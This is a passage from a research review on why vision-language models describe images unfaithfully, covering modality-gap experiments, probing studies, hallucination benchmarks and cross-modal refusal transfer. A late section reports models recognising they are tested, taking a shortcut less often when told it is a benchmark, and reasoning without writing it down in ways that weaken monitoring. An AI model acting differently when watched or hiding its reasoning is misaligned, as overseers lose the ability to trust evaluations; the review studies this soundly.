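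The gap was 23.2 points with no extra data, 26.8 with the text-only instructions, and 16.7 with the pictures. Hua and colleagues repeated the experiment on InternVL3-8B with a smaller sample. Its accuracy with pictures rose from 43.8% to 51.8%, while its accuracy with words hardly changed, so the gap narrowed because the model got better at using pictures.

But the training closely resembled the test, since both replaced words with pictures. On more ordinary questions about images, the extra training data barely changed Qwen2-VL-7B's scores. The model scored 63.9 on GQA with the data and 63.8 without it, and 62.3 on TextVQA with the data and 62.5 without it. If the training had made the model generally better at interpreting images, these scores should have risen.

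TokenSwap also measures only answers, so we can't tell whether the training brought the vectors for a picture of a gas tank and the words "gas tank" closer together or taught the later layers to treat two very different inputs alike. The experiment is good evidence that training can make a model's answers depend less on whether information arrives in words or pictures, but only indirect evidence that closer representations make descriptions of images more faithful.

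### Why closing the gap can make a model less accurate

Sato and colleagues avoided the complications of extra training by moving CLIP's finished vectors directly. CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing its vector with a text vector for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the most similar. If g is the average image vector minus the average text vector, the shift is:

new image vector = x − αg

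new text vector = t + αg

Setting α to 0 leaves the vectors unchanged, while setting it to 0.5 moves both averages to their midpoint and removes the mean gap, apart from a small effect of rescaling the vectors to length 1 afterwards. Sato and colleagues tested 21 values of α, some of which widened the gap, on ten collections of photographs. Accuracy rose slightly at first, then fell, and at α = 0.5 it averaged 15.1 points below the original model's. A larger version of CLIP lost 10.5 points.

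Accuracy can fall because the shift favours some classes over others. Ignoring the rescaling, the new score for class c is:

(x − αg)·(t_c + αg) = x·t_c + α(x·g) − α(g·t_c) − α²‖g‖²

For a given photograph, α(x·g) and α²‖g‖² are the same for every class, so they can't change which class wins. But −α(g·t_c) differs between classes. Each class therefore gets a bonus of α times its bias:

b_c = −g·t_c = (average text vector)·t_c − (average image vector)·t_c

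A class gains the most if its text vector resembles the average text vector but not the average image vector. This gain is the same whatever the photograph shows.

Suppose CLIP gives a photograph of a dog a score of 0.28 for "dog" and 0.26 for "wolf", and the biases of the two classes are 0.40 and 0.46. With α = 0.1, the scores become 0.32 and 0.306, and CLIP still chooses "dog". With α = 0.5, they become 0.48 and 0.49, and it chooses "wolf". The answer becomes wrong once α times the wrong class's extra bias exceeds the right class's original lead.

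In the experiments, classes with a larger bias received more predictions. The rank correlation between a class's bias and the number of photographs assigned to it at α = 0.5 averaged 0.74 over the ten collections. At the least accurate setting for each collection, the shift turned a total of 33,804 correct predictions into wrong ones. On average, five classes in each collection received 67% of these errors.

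Sato and colleagues also tested the explanation by subtracting αb_c from each class's score after the shift. Predictions became less concentrated in every collection, and the model regained part of its lost accuracy in most of them. This is good evidence that the bias causes at least some of the damage.

Another of their checks shows that removing the gap isn't always harmful. They subtracted the average image vector from every image vector and the average text vector from every text vector, which moves both averages to zero. Compared with the original model, accuracy ranged from 4.2 points lower on photographs of flowers to 4.1 points higher on satellite images. Two ways of closing the same gap can therefore have very different effects, so the size of the mean gap doesn't determine accuracy.

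Learned corrections can also avoid the problem. CLIPRefine, which trains CLIP further to bring its image and text representations closer together, narrowed the gap while maintaining or improving average accuracy. But this training also changes the encoders, so any improvement may not come from the narrower gap.

These results concern classification with a fixed list of labels, and Sato and colleagues caution against extending them to captions or questions about images. LLaVA's language model can do much more with an image vector than compare it with a label. The experiment still undermines the assumption that a smaller average gap is better in itself.

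### Can image vectors be too much like text?

Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Language Overwrites Vision* that fused models suffer from "over-alignment". In their account, training makes image vectors usable by the language model partly by giving them generic features of text. These features carry no information about the particular image and obscure its details, so the model relies more on which words usually occur together. For example, it might report a cup that isn't in the image because it has recognised a dining table.

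To find the generic features, Saini and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the token vectors of captions from the training data. This method finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The top few directions were almost the same for different text datasets, while later ones depended more on the dataset. In the early and middle layers of the language model, image vectors overlapped heavily with the space spanned by the directions found in the captions. Most of that overlap disappeared when the researchers left out the top few directions.

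They then removed those directions from the image vectors:

v′ = v − Σᵢ [(v − m)·kᵢ] kᵢ

Here v is an image vector, m is the average text vector, and the sum covers the top text directions kᵢ, each of length 1. Suppose m is (1, 0), v is (4, 2), and the only direction to remove is horizontal. Horizontally, v is 3 units from m, so the formula subtracts 3 and leaves (1, 2). Every image vector ends up with a horizontal value of 1, so that direction no longer carries information about the image. The vertical value, which might help identify what the picture shows, is unchanged.

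The method requires no further training. These are the results, in percent, except for POPE, which is a score out of 100:

| Model | Captions with a hallucination (CHAIRs) | Hallucinated share of named objects (CHAIRi) | Real objects mentioned (recall) | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.8 | 15.8 | 77.9 | 82.8 |
| After removal | 45.6 | 13.0 | 75.1 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.2 | 10.4 | 67.1 | 87.3 |
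| After removal | 29.8 | 8.2 | 67.5 | 88.4 |

LLaVA-1.5 named fewer real objects after the change, so it may have hallucinated less partly because it named fewer objects overall, but a rough calculation suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. For every 100 objects in the photographs, the original model named about 78, plus about 15 that were absent. After the change, it named about 75, plus about 11 that were absent. The number of real objects named fell by about 4%, and the number of absent ones by about 23%. The result for Qwen2.5-VL is more convincing because its hallucinations decreased without any loss of recall.

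Saini and colleagues also removed the top two directions while fine-tuning the adapters of both models on two captioning datasets. This improved caption scores by 1.7 to 3.5 points over ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, on a test in which a language model compares each caption with reference captions. They attribute the improvement entirely to removing the language bias.

That conclusion needs another control. They varied how many text directions they removed and at which layer, but did not compare the results with removing directions unrelated to text. Image vectors might have a few dominant directions that obscure detail for reasons unrelated to text, and removing any of these might help.

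A fairer control than removing random directions would be to remove directions that account for as much of the variation among image vectors as the top text directions do, but that have little to do with text. LLaVA-1.5-7B's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so two random directions account for only about 0.05% of a vector's squared length on average. Removing them should have almost no effect, which would make that control too easy to beat.

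The comparison with other methods doesn't show what caused the improvement either. VISTA, an earlier method that steers a model's internal vectors as it generates text, reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions containing a hallucination to 46.4%, with a recall of 75.7%. VISTA achieved nearly the same result without removing any text directions.

"Over-alignment" is also a confusing name for what the method changes. In the two-dimensional example, the removal reduced the image vector's distance from the average text vector from 3.6 units to 2. In general, the formula only deletes part of the difference between v and m, so at the layer where researchers apply it, the mean gap between images and the captions used to calculate m can only shrink or stay the same. The method removes variation among image vectors along the main directions of text. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that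 moving image vectors further from text makes a model more faithful.

### How both findings can be true

Gideoni and colleagues found that models with better-matched components tended to make fewer errors, while Saini and colleagues reduced errors by making image vectors less like text in one respect. These findings are compatible because the studies measured different properties. In their 37-model study, Gideoni and colleagues compared vision encoders with a separate language model, before an adapter joined them, and measured whether both placed the same items near each other. Saini and colleagues measured how much image vectors inside finished models varied along the main directions of text. Image vectors can overlap heavily with those directions and still group the images wrongly.

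A version of the earlier four-item example with a third coordinate shows how removing the overlap can improve the match:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | (1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) |
| Images | (1, 0, 5) | (−1, 0, 4) | (0, 1, −5) | (0, −1, −4) |

Suppose the third coordinate is the direction along which individual words vary most, perhaps because it separates nouns from words like "the" and "in". Its values average to zero over each caption. The images have large values on it that are unrelated to what they show. These values put image A closest to image B, although captions A and B are the furthest apart. With two neighbours per item, the mutual nearest-neighbour score is 0.5. Removing the third coordinate eliminates the overlap with the main text direction and raises the neighbour score to 1.

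Some evidence from real models is consistent with this. Saini and colleagues used the logit lens to find the most probable word for individual image patches before and after removing generic text features. For a few example patches, the top results were mostly punctuation and words such as "a", "in" and "by" before the removal, but included "bench", "doorway" and "refrigerator" afterwards. The examples are few and may be unusually clear, but in them the removal brought image patches closer to words that describe them. Simple probes also became better at identifying which of COCO's 80 kinds of object were in an image.

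Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) also treat shared and separate features differently in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*. They used a network that breaks a model's internal vectors into simpler features, and sorted these into visual, textual and cross-modal ones. They used the cross-modal features to calculate how well the image supports a response, then trained the model to prefer responses with higher scores. This reduced hallucinations more than using a language model as the judge did, for three models on three benchmarks. The method separates out features of style and hedging, which can make a response sound good whatever the image shows, but does not try to bring all image and text vectors together.

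Researchers could test the reconciliation by applying Saini and colleagues' method to the 37 LLaVA models and measuring the neighbour score between images and captions before and after. If the removal works by uncovering structure that vision and language share, the score should rise most in the models whose errors fall most. If errors fall but the score doesn't rise, the method must work some other way.

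## Which unfaithful outputs have other causes?

Bringing image vectors closer to text can fix only the errors that the mismatch causes. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that calls a red traffic light green. The answer alone doesn't show where the mistake arose, and there are at least four possibilities:

| Where the error arises | What happens to the red light | Could a mismatch score detect it? |
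|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | Red and green lights get almost the same vector | Sometimes, if the missing detail changes which images are neighbours |
| Adapter | The encoder's vectors distinguish the colours, but the adapter's output doesn't | Only if researchers measure after the adapter |
| Language model | The colour reaches the language model but doesn't determine the answer | Not reliably, because the image vectors may match the text well |
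| Earlier text | The model has already written that the cars are moving, which makes "green" likely | Only if the score compares each new word with the image |

In LLaVA and most similar models, the image comes before the question, and each position takes in information only from earlier positions. The image vectors are therefore the same for every question, so a score based on them can't separate a model's right answers about a photograph from its wrong ones.

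### Did the encoder miss the detail?

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for encoder blindness. They searched two large image collections for pairs of photographs that look clearly different but have nearly the same CLIP vector. A pair qualified if its cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, which tends to retain more visual detail. A model built on CLIP may be unable to tell such photographs apart, however good its adapter is. Questions about these pairs make up MMVP, one of the benchmarks in Gideoni and colleagues' comparison of 37 models.

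But nearly identical vectors can still contain the detail. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.95 are 0.32 apart, and an adapter can learn to magnify a small, consistent difference. Also, the search compared one vector per image, while LLaVA-1.5's language model receives 576 vectors per image.

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, looked for the point at which information disappears. They trained simple probes on the vectors at successive stages of several models and compared them with the models' written answers. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT, in percent:

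| Task | Probe on encoder | Probe on adapter output | Probe on language model output | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 98.6 | 98.2 | 94.2 | 95.9 |
| Dog breeds and bird species | 90.2 | 86.1 | 30.0 | 24.5 |
| Counting up to four objects | 94.4 | 95.7 | 81.2 | 81.2 |

The encoder separates most of the breeds and species, so missing visual information can't explain the poor answers. Chandhok and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause. Only 0.17% of LLaVA's 665,000 fine-tuning examples, or about 1,100, concerned dog breeds. This resembles the experiment in which Gideoni and colleagues withheld umbrellas and pizzas from the paired data. It may well be a form of mismatch, because the vectors distinguish the breeds but the language model hasn't learned which names go with them.

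Chandhok and colleagues agree with Tong and colleagues about spatial relations, because probes on the encoder did poorly at classifying whether one object was above, below or beside another. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Chandhok and colleagues averaged all the patch vectors before training the probes, which removes much of the information about where things are. The models' written answers were also right more often than the probes' predictions, so unless the models were guessing well, the encoder must have captured more about position than the probes detected.

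Weak image vectors don't always lead to errors either. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) disabled parts of the attention mechanism in three CLIP-based models. When this reduced the context in the image vectors, the language model largely made up for the loss.

### Did the adapter lose it?

LLaVA's adapter has room to keep all the information it receives, because in the 7-billion-parameter version it turns about 590,000 numbers per image into 2.4 million. Other adapters have to compress their input. Qwen2.5-VL's adapter merges every four neighbouring patches, reducing about 737,000 numbers to 516,000. The adapter in Idefics2, another open model, reduces 664,000 to 262,000.

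In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how many of an image's nearest neighbours stay the same after it passes through the adapter. LLaVA and Idefics2 kept roughly half, and Qwen2.5-VL only about a tenth. Yet in a search for photographs of the same bird species, Qwen2.5-VL's top five results included a correct one 26.4% of the time with the adapter's output, up from 11.7% with the encoder's. For LLaVA, the rate fell from 21.8% to 17.2%. An adapter can therefore rearrange an encoder's vectors drastically and still make them more useful.

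They also trained a network to reconstruct the encoder's patch vectors from the adapter's output, assuming that badly reconstructed patches have lost detail. In one example, LLaVA was asked for the fifth number in a photograph and answered 18. The correct number was 8, and its patches were among the ten with the highest reconstruction error.

Across whole datasets, images with a higher reconstruction error tended to get worse captions, but the link was weak. On COCO, the rank correlation was −0.08 for LLaVA and −0.21 for Idefics2, and there was none for Qwen2.5-VL. A high error may also mean that the reconstruction network failed, not the adapter. A vision-language mismatch score that uses the adapter's output could reflect some of the information the adapter loses, but one blurred digit would hardly change a score for the whole image.

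### Did the language model use it?

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared fused models with their own vision encoders on tasks that need no outside knowledge. In one, the first photograph has a marked point, the second has four, and the task is to find the one that matches. To test an encoder alone, they chose the point whose patch vector was most similar to the original's. In another task, which of two objects is closer to the camera, they trained a small network to estimate depth from the encoder's vectors. They then put the same questions to a fused model containing the same frozen encoder, first with the images and then with blank ones. The table gives accuracy in percent:

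| Task | Encoder | Encoder alone | Fused model | Fused model, blank images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching points | DINOv2 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Matching points | CLIP | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| Closer object | DINOv2 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Closer object | CLIP | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 |

The CLIP-based model was slightly worse at matching points with real images than with blank ones. If poor correspondence with language were the main problem, the model should have kept most of its encoder's ability, because CLIP learned from captions.

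Probes showed that the information mostly survived the adapter and the layers of the language model. Fu and colleagues then fine-tuned one component at a time on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. Tuning the language model usually helped most. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) had reached a similar conclusion about simple geometric questions, such as whether two circles overlap. Training a short prefix for the prompt on 1,000 examples made little difference, which is some evidence that Fu and colleagues' results weren't caused by unfamiliar questions about lettered dots.

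A successful probe shows that information is present, but it may be in a form the language model can't use, which would still be a mismatch. Veikherman and colleagues' method separates these possibilities better because it uses the logit lens, which converts image vectors into rankings of the words in the language model's vocabulary. For a patch showing the traffic light, their score is the share of other colour words that rank below "red". A small classifier combines the scores from all the layers. If "red" consistently ranks high, the colour is already in a form that the language model connects with the right word.

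They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about colours, materials and shapes, using 6,074 photographs. The method found evidence of both the object and its correct attribute in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Since the classifier can be wrong, they also added noise to the object and ran it again, which gives a limit:

share of errors lacking evidence ≤ share with none detected ÷ share with none detected after adding noise

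For LLaVA, the first share on the right is 15.6%, and the published results imply that the second is about 69%. So at most 22.5% of the errors lacked evidence, and at least 77.5% had it. For Qwen, at least 61.0% had it. The calculation assumes that the classifier finds nothing at least as often when the evidence is missing as when noise obscures it. This assumption could fail for objects with a typical colour. A patch that resembles a banana might rank "yellow" highly even if the encoder had lost the colour, and adding noise wouldn't reveal this because it hides the banana too.

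Increasing the language model's attention to the object corrected 25.2% of the errors with detected evidence and 12% of those without. The difference supports the diagnosis, although three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained. In *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026), Liu et al. similarly raised accuracy in four model families by highlighting the relevant parts of the image.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested whether models answer correctly more often when they represent a visual detail strongly. It measured strength as the distance between a model's internal vectors for two images that differ in that detail. Across 3,451 combinations of model and image pair, this distance predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.528, barely above chance. The distance doesn't measure vision-language mismatch, but a mismatch score could fail for the same reason,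 because a model can represent the right detail clearly and still give another answer a higher probability at the last layer. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, also found that evidence for the right answer was readable in the middle layers but had little effect on the output until the final ones.

Some evidence that models leave visual information unused partly reflects how researchers chose their examples. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports that probes on six models' vision encoders distinguished altered images from clean ones with 72–79% accuracy, while the models' answers rarely changed. But the 83 images were selected because altering them had barely changed Qwen3-VL's output, so at least for that model, the selection ensured that answers would rarely change. Random guessing would also give a probe about 50% accuracy, so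 the gap between probe accuracy and the rate of changed answers looks larger than it is.

### Conflicts that models detect but don't report

Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Senses Wide Shut*, used 500 film clips to test models that process video, sound and text. Some of their questions contain a false detail. For example, one asks about the colour of a woman's dress and mentions a man in a blue polo shirt, but his shirt is maroon. The answer options include one stating that the visual detail is incorrect.

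Seven of eight open models chose that option for at most 16.2% of the false visual details. OmniVinci, for example, answered 75.4% of ordinary visual questions correctly but rejected only 6.6% of the false details. Qwen3-Omni and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected far more of the false details (72.8% and 94.0%) but answered only 40.6% and 50.2% of ordinary visual questions correctly.

Probes on the models' internal vectors could distinguish false visual details from true ones with up to 86% accuracy, excluding one model with suspiciously high results. Much of that accuracy came from the wording, since a classifier that used only the question's text reached 73.4%. After Nguyen and colleagues removed the features that text could predict, the probes still scored 77–81%. The models therefore had some visual evidence of the conflict, though less than one would infer from the 86% figure. Using the probes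 to adjust the probabilities of the answer options raised average accuracy over ordinary and false questions by 9.9 points, while lowering accuracy on the ordinary ones by at most 3 points.

These failures are milder than most object hallucinations. A model that ignores the wrong shirt colour and says the dress is red has described the dress correctly, but it did not correct the false statement, which could still mislead someone who relies on the answer.

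### Answers based on expectation

The three-legged chicken comes from VLMBias, a benchmark that Vo and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. They generated pictures of 91 animals (23 birds and 68 mammals), each with one extra leg. They produced each picture at three sizes, for a total of 273 images, to help show whether low resolution causes the wrong counts. If a model says that a five-legged dog has four legs at every size, it is probably relying on what dogs usually look like.

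The expectation could instead come from the vision encoder, which also learns mostly from animals with the usual number of legs and might represent the fifth leg poorly. Fu and colleagues' test with blank images provides better evidence about the language model. On their multiple-choice tasks, fused models chose each option about as often with blank images as with real ones, so the language model's biases largely determined the pattern of answers.

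A mismatch score would probably miss the five-legged dog. Its picture and caption resemble those of ordinary dogs, so the two networks would place it among the same neighbours. Mismatch may still help to rank models, since those with better-matched encoders tended to do better on VLMBias in Gideoni and colleagues' comparison.

In other cases, mismatch is hard to separate from reliance on language. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that models compare named objects much better than unnamed ones, even when probes find enough visual information for both. Teaching a model arbitrary names for new shapes removed much of the difference. A shape without a name has no obvious counterpart in the language model, and the training may have helped by supplying one.

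Newer models don't always favour text. Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, gave ten models an image, a sentence and a sound that each pointed to a different answer. Eight models chose the image's answer more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it 72% of the time and chose the sentence's answer 7% of the time. But a model that favours images over sentences in its input can still make errors because of expectations it learned in training. For example, it could choose a picture of a bird over a sentence about a car and still miscount the bird's legs because it learned to expect two.

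### Errors that begin in the model's own text

In *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that writes "knife" and, because of that word, adds a fork that isn't there. This mistake can lead to others because the model treats the invented fork like any other part of the description.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering produce much more text in which this can happen. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (Ma, Suo et al., 2026) studied one such model, R1-Onevision-7B. The hallucination rates in its reasoning and in its final answers had a correlation above 0.96. While writing an answer, the model gave the image less than 4% of the attention it divided between the image and the reasoning. Steps in which it made loose associations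 contained about five times as many hallucinations as other steps.

The correlation doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the wrong answers, since a confusing photograph could cause errors in both. Low attention to the image doesn't prove it either, because accurate reasoning can include what the image shows. Ma and colleagues provide stronger evidence from an intervention. They used the logit lens to measure how widely the support for each possible next word was spread over the image. During associative steps, they lowered the probability of words whose support was widely spread. For GRIT-3B, another reasoning model, this reduced the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object from 23.8% to 16.0%.

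A mismatch score calculated before the model starts writing can't detect this kind of error, because the text that leads the model to invent the fork hasn't been written yet. Ma and colleagues' measure can detect it because it checks each new word against the image, and GLSim could in principle do so for the same reason.

### High scores without close attention to the image

Some benchmarks hardly require the image. Chodavarapu wrote 500 questions about how parts of a scene relate, such as whether the man is wearing the pants or the pants are wearing the man. Six models answered 66–95% of them correctly when shown a grey image instead of the photograph. With one version of the prompt, LLaVA-1.5 got 90.2% right without the photograph and 83.2% with it.

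Models need an image to do well on POPE, but they may not need detailed visual information about the object they are asked about. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy fell to near chance without an image. When they randomly deleted 75% of the image vectors, accuracy fell by only about 3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and a small Qwen3 model. The encoder had already mixed information between patches, so the remaining vectors may have contained some of the same information as the deleted ones.

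Lan and colleagues therefore also changed the photographs themselves. They took POPE questions about objects that were present and blacked out either the object's exact outline or the whole rectangle around it. In another version, they used an image generator to replace the object with something unrelated. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers:

| Model | Original | Object blacked out | Rectangle blacked out | Object replaced |
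|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |

A blacked-out object still has a recognisable silhouette, so some of the "yes" answers in the second column are reasonable. In the last column, the correct answer is always "no", so every "yes" is an error. The rest of the scene probably explains many of these errors, since a baseball field makes a glove likely even if the player is now holding something else.

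Even when an answer stayed the same, its support often weakened. Lan and colleagues measured this with a margin:

margin = log p(yes) − log p(no)

If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 60%, the margin falls from 2.94 to 0.41, but the answer still counts as "yes", so accuracy doesn't change.

A model can therefore score well by recognising scenes. If the type of scene settles 80% of a benchmark's yes/no questions and the model guesses the rest, it will be right 90% of the time without checking for the object. Nearest-neighbour scores of mismatch mostly reflect coarse agreement about scenes, so they could correlate with POPE accuracy because both depend on scene recognition. The correlation would then be weak evidence about whether a model checks for the object.

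### Do different errors occur on the same images?

If one underlying fault caused most grounding failures, images that produced one kind of error would tend to produce others. Chodavarapu tested this on 200 images. For each image, he compared accuracy on questions about positions, colours, counts and parts with the error rate on up to six questions about whether an object was present. The correlation was −0.05, with a 95% interval from about −0.19 to 0.09.

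The measurements are too noisy to show that the two kinds of error are unrelated. The test set has 423 compositional questions, or about two per image, so a single lucky guess changes an image's score a lot. Noise weakens a correlation as follows:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

With reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, a true correlation of −0.4 would appear as −0.14, which is inside the interval. Also, all the hallucination rates came from LLaVA-1.5-7B, so only one of the three comparisons used the same model for both measures.

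If more precise tests confirm that object hallucination and compositional errors are uncorrelated, the squares of one mismatch score's correlations with the two error rates can't add up to more than 1. A score that correlates at 0.9 with object hallucination could then correlate at no more than 0.44 with compositional errors.

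## Is internal alignment a useful safety target alongside behaviour?

Mismatch between vision and language explains only some unfaithful outputs, but developers might still want to reduce it as a safeguard against errors their tests miss. Shu and colleagues argue that strong representational alignment typically supports accurate and factual answers. How much protection alignment adds depends on what is supposed to agree with what, and on whether developers use alignment measurements to find problems or train the model to score well on them.

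### Three targets

A developer can aim for good outputs, which are faithful to the image and, in the broader safety sense, do what people intend. A second possible target is agreement between the model's components, which means that the vision encoder and the language model treat the same things as similar. A third is agreement between the model's representations and people's, which means that the model treats things as similar when people do.

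Each can hold without the others, as these invented examples show:

| Example | Good output? | Do the components agree? | Do they match people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder groups animals by background and the language model groups them by the length of their names, but the adapter has memorised zebras and the model names one correctly | Yes | No | No |
| Both components group everyone in a white coat with doctors, and the model calls a fishmonger a doctor | No | Yes | No |
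| The encoder groups animals as people do, but the language model doesn't, and the model calls a zebra a giraffe | No | No | The encoder does |

The first example is more plausible than it looks. Smith and colleagues stitched a network that recognised only colours into one that recognised digits, and the combined network gave the assigned digit every time.

In the last example, only the encoder matches people. If both components matched people perfectly, they would also have to match each other. But partial matches guarantee much less. Suppose the encoder's similarities have a correlation of a with people's judgments, and the language model's have a correlation of b. The lowest possible correlation between the two components is:

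ab − √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

If a and b are both 0.9, the correlation between the two components must be at least 0.62. If both are 0.7, the minimum is about −0.02, so two components can each look fairly human-like and still be uncorrelated with each other.

### What tests of behaviour can miss

The main argument for examining a model's internals is that tests cover few of the situations in which it will be used. If a model answers n independent test questions without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 3,000 correct answers, that limit is 0.1%, so a model that answers a million questions a day could still get 1,000 of them wrong. This limit holds only if real questions resemble the test questions.

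A model may also recognise a test. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026), a summary of research by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In at least one case, considering this seems to change what a model does, though it doesn't have to. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post that describes its results as very tentative, reports a test of Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same statement hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

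Developers can also read what a model writes while it reasons, but this is becoming less informative. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI research, describes a test of how hard a maths problem models can solve without writing down their working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these figures, that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

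Internal measurements can reveal things that a model doesn't write. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an example from Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each test transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that the internal readings linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice. 43% of transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, neither figure measures whether this awareness made the models behave better or worse.

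These findings are about recent models carrying out long tasks, and they support internal measurement in general more than they support measuring mismatch. A similarity score for captioned photographs can't show whether a model has recognised that it is being tested. It also has the sampling problem, because researchers calculate it from a limited set of images. If the set includes nothing like an X-ray, a good score is only weak evidence that the components agree on X-rays. However, researchers can calculate the score for any images that have captions, without anyone having to judge the model's answers.

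### Do refusals learned from text carry over to images?

Developers mostly use text to train language models to refuse harmful requests. If a fused model represented a picture much as it represents a description of the same thing, it should refuse both or neither. Refusals are therefore a natural test of whether agreement between components matters for safety.

Early fused models failed this test. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, collected 20,531 images of things such as weapons, blood and insulting gestures, and had a model write a caption for each. They then asked three fused models to describe the content, given either the image or the caption. All three handled captions about as cautiously as their original language models did, but almost never refused images. For guns, for example, Qwen-VL-Chat refused 87% of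 the captions and 6% of the images.

Xu and colleagues attribute the failure of refusals to carry over from text to images to poor agreement between image and text vectors in the layers where refusals arise. They designed a training method that uses related text to guide the image vectors, and report that the model then refused on images without any safety training on them. But refusing isn't always better, since their image collection includes photographs of alcohol and cigarettes, which a model could reasonably describe.

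Refusals in newer models still depend mainly on the text. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired harmful and harmless questions with different kinds of images. When the question was harmful, five of the ten models refused more than 90% of the time whatever the image showed. When only the image was harmful, nine of the ten refused less than 26% of the time. Many of those answers may have been fine, since the question was harmless, and Li and colleagues count refusals in this condition as excessive caution.

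Four of the ten models showed the same pattern even though they were natively multimodal, meaning that their developers did not attach a vision encoder to a finished language model. This result is more important for the mismatch hypothesis because it means that joining two separately trained networks can't be the whole explanation. Safety training that consists mostly of text could produce the pattern by itself.

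D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, found that the internal signal for refusing text partly works for images, but that something all images have in common obscures it. In the model they examined most closely, this signal marked both harmless and harmful pictures as something to refuse. They estimated the common part from pictures filled with random colours and subtracted it. Harmful images then moved towards refusal and harmless ones towards acceptance. This resembles the shifted square in the four-item example, where the shape is right and only the position is wrong. A gap could therefore make a model too cautious as well as not cautious enough.

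*Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) compared Modality Integration Rate (MIR), a measure of the gap, with the share of unsafe answers in five models. The correlation was 0.71 with MIR measured in the finished models and 0.78 with MIR measured after the first training stage. With five models, a correlation of 0.71 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.46 to 0.98. Some of the models are also closely related, including two versions of LLaVA-1.5.

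Their intervention provides better evidence. Adding a penalty for distance between image and text vectors during LLaVA-1.5's first training stage reduced the average share of unsafe answers across seven tests from 50.4% to 44.8%. The share fell by 16.3 percentage points on one test but by 0.2 points or less on two others. The average also remained far above the 12.4% for the language model on text alone. Two methods that instead made the vision encoder harder to mislead worked slightly better, lowering the average to 44.2% and 43.9%. Reducing the gap seems to help refusals carry over from text to images, but only in some situations, and other methods can work as well.

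### Should a model represent things as people do?

Agreement between components doesn't guarantee that either of them organises the world in a way people would recognise. In *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues review research on human-like representations from cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning. They divide the work into measuring how similar two systems' representations are, translating them into a shared space, and changing one system to make it more like another. They also ask whether systems with similar representations behave similarly, a question that also applies to vision and language in fused models.

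A common way to compare a model with people is an odd-one-out task. People see three pictures and choose the one that fits least. For the model, researchers find the two pictures whose vectors are most similar and count the third as its choice. Suppose the pictures show a wolf in a forest, a dog in a living room and a sofa in a living room. Most people would pick the sofa. If the model's cosine similarity is 0.6 for the wolf and the dog but 0.7 for the dog and the sofa, its choice is the wolf. The score is the share of trios on which the model agrees with people, and random guessing gives 33%.

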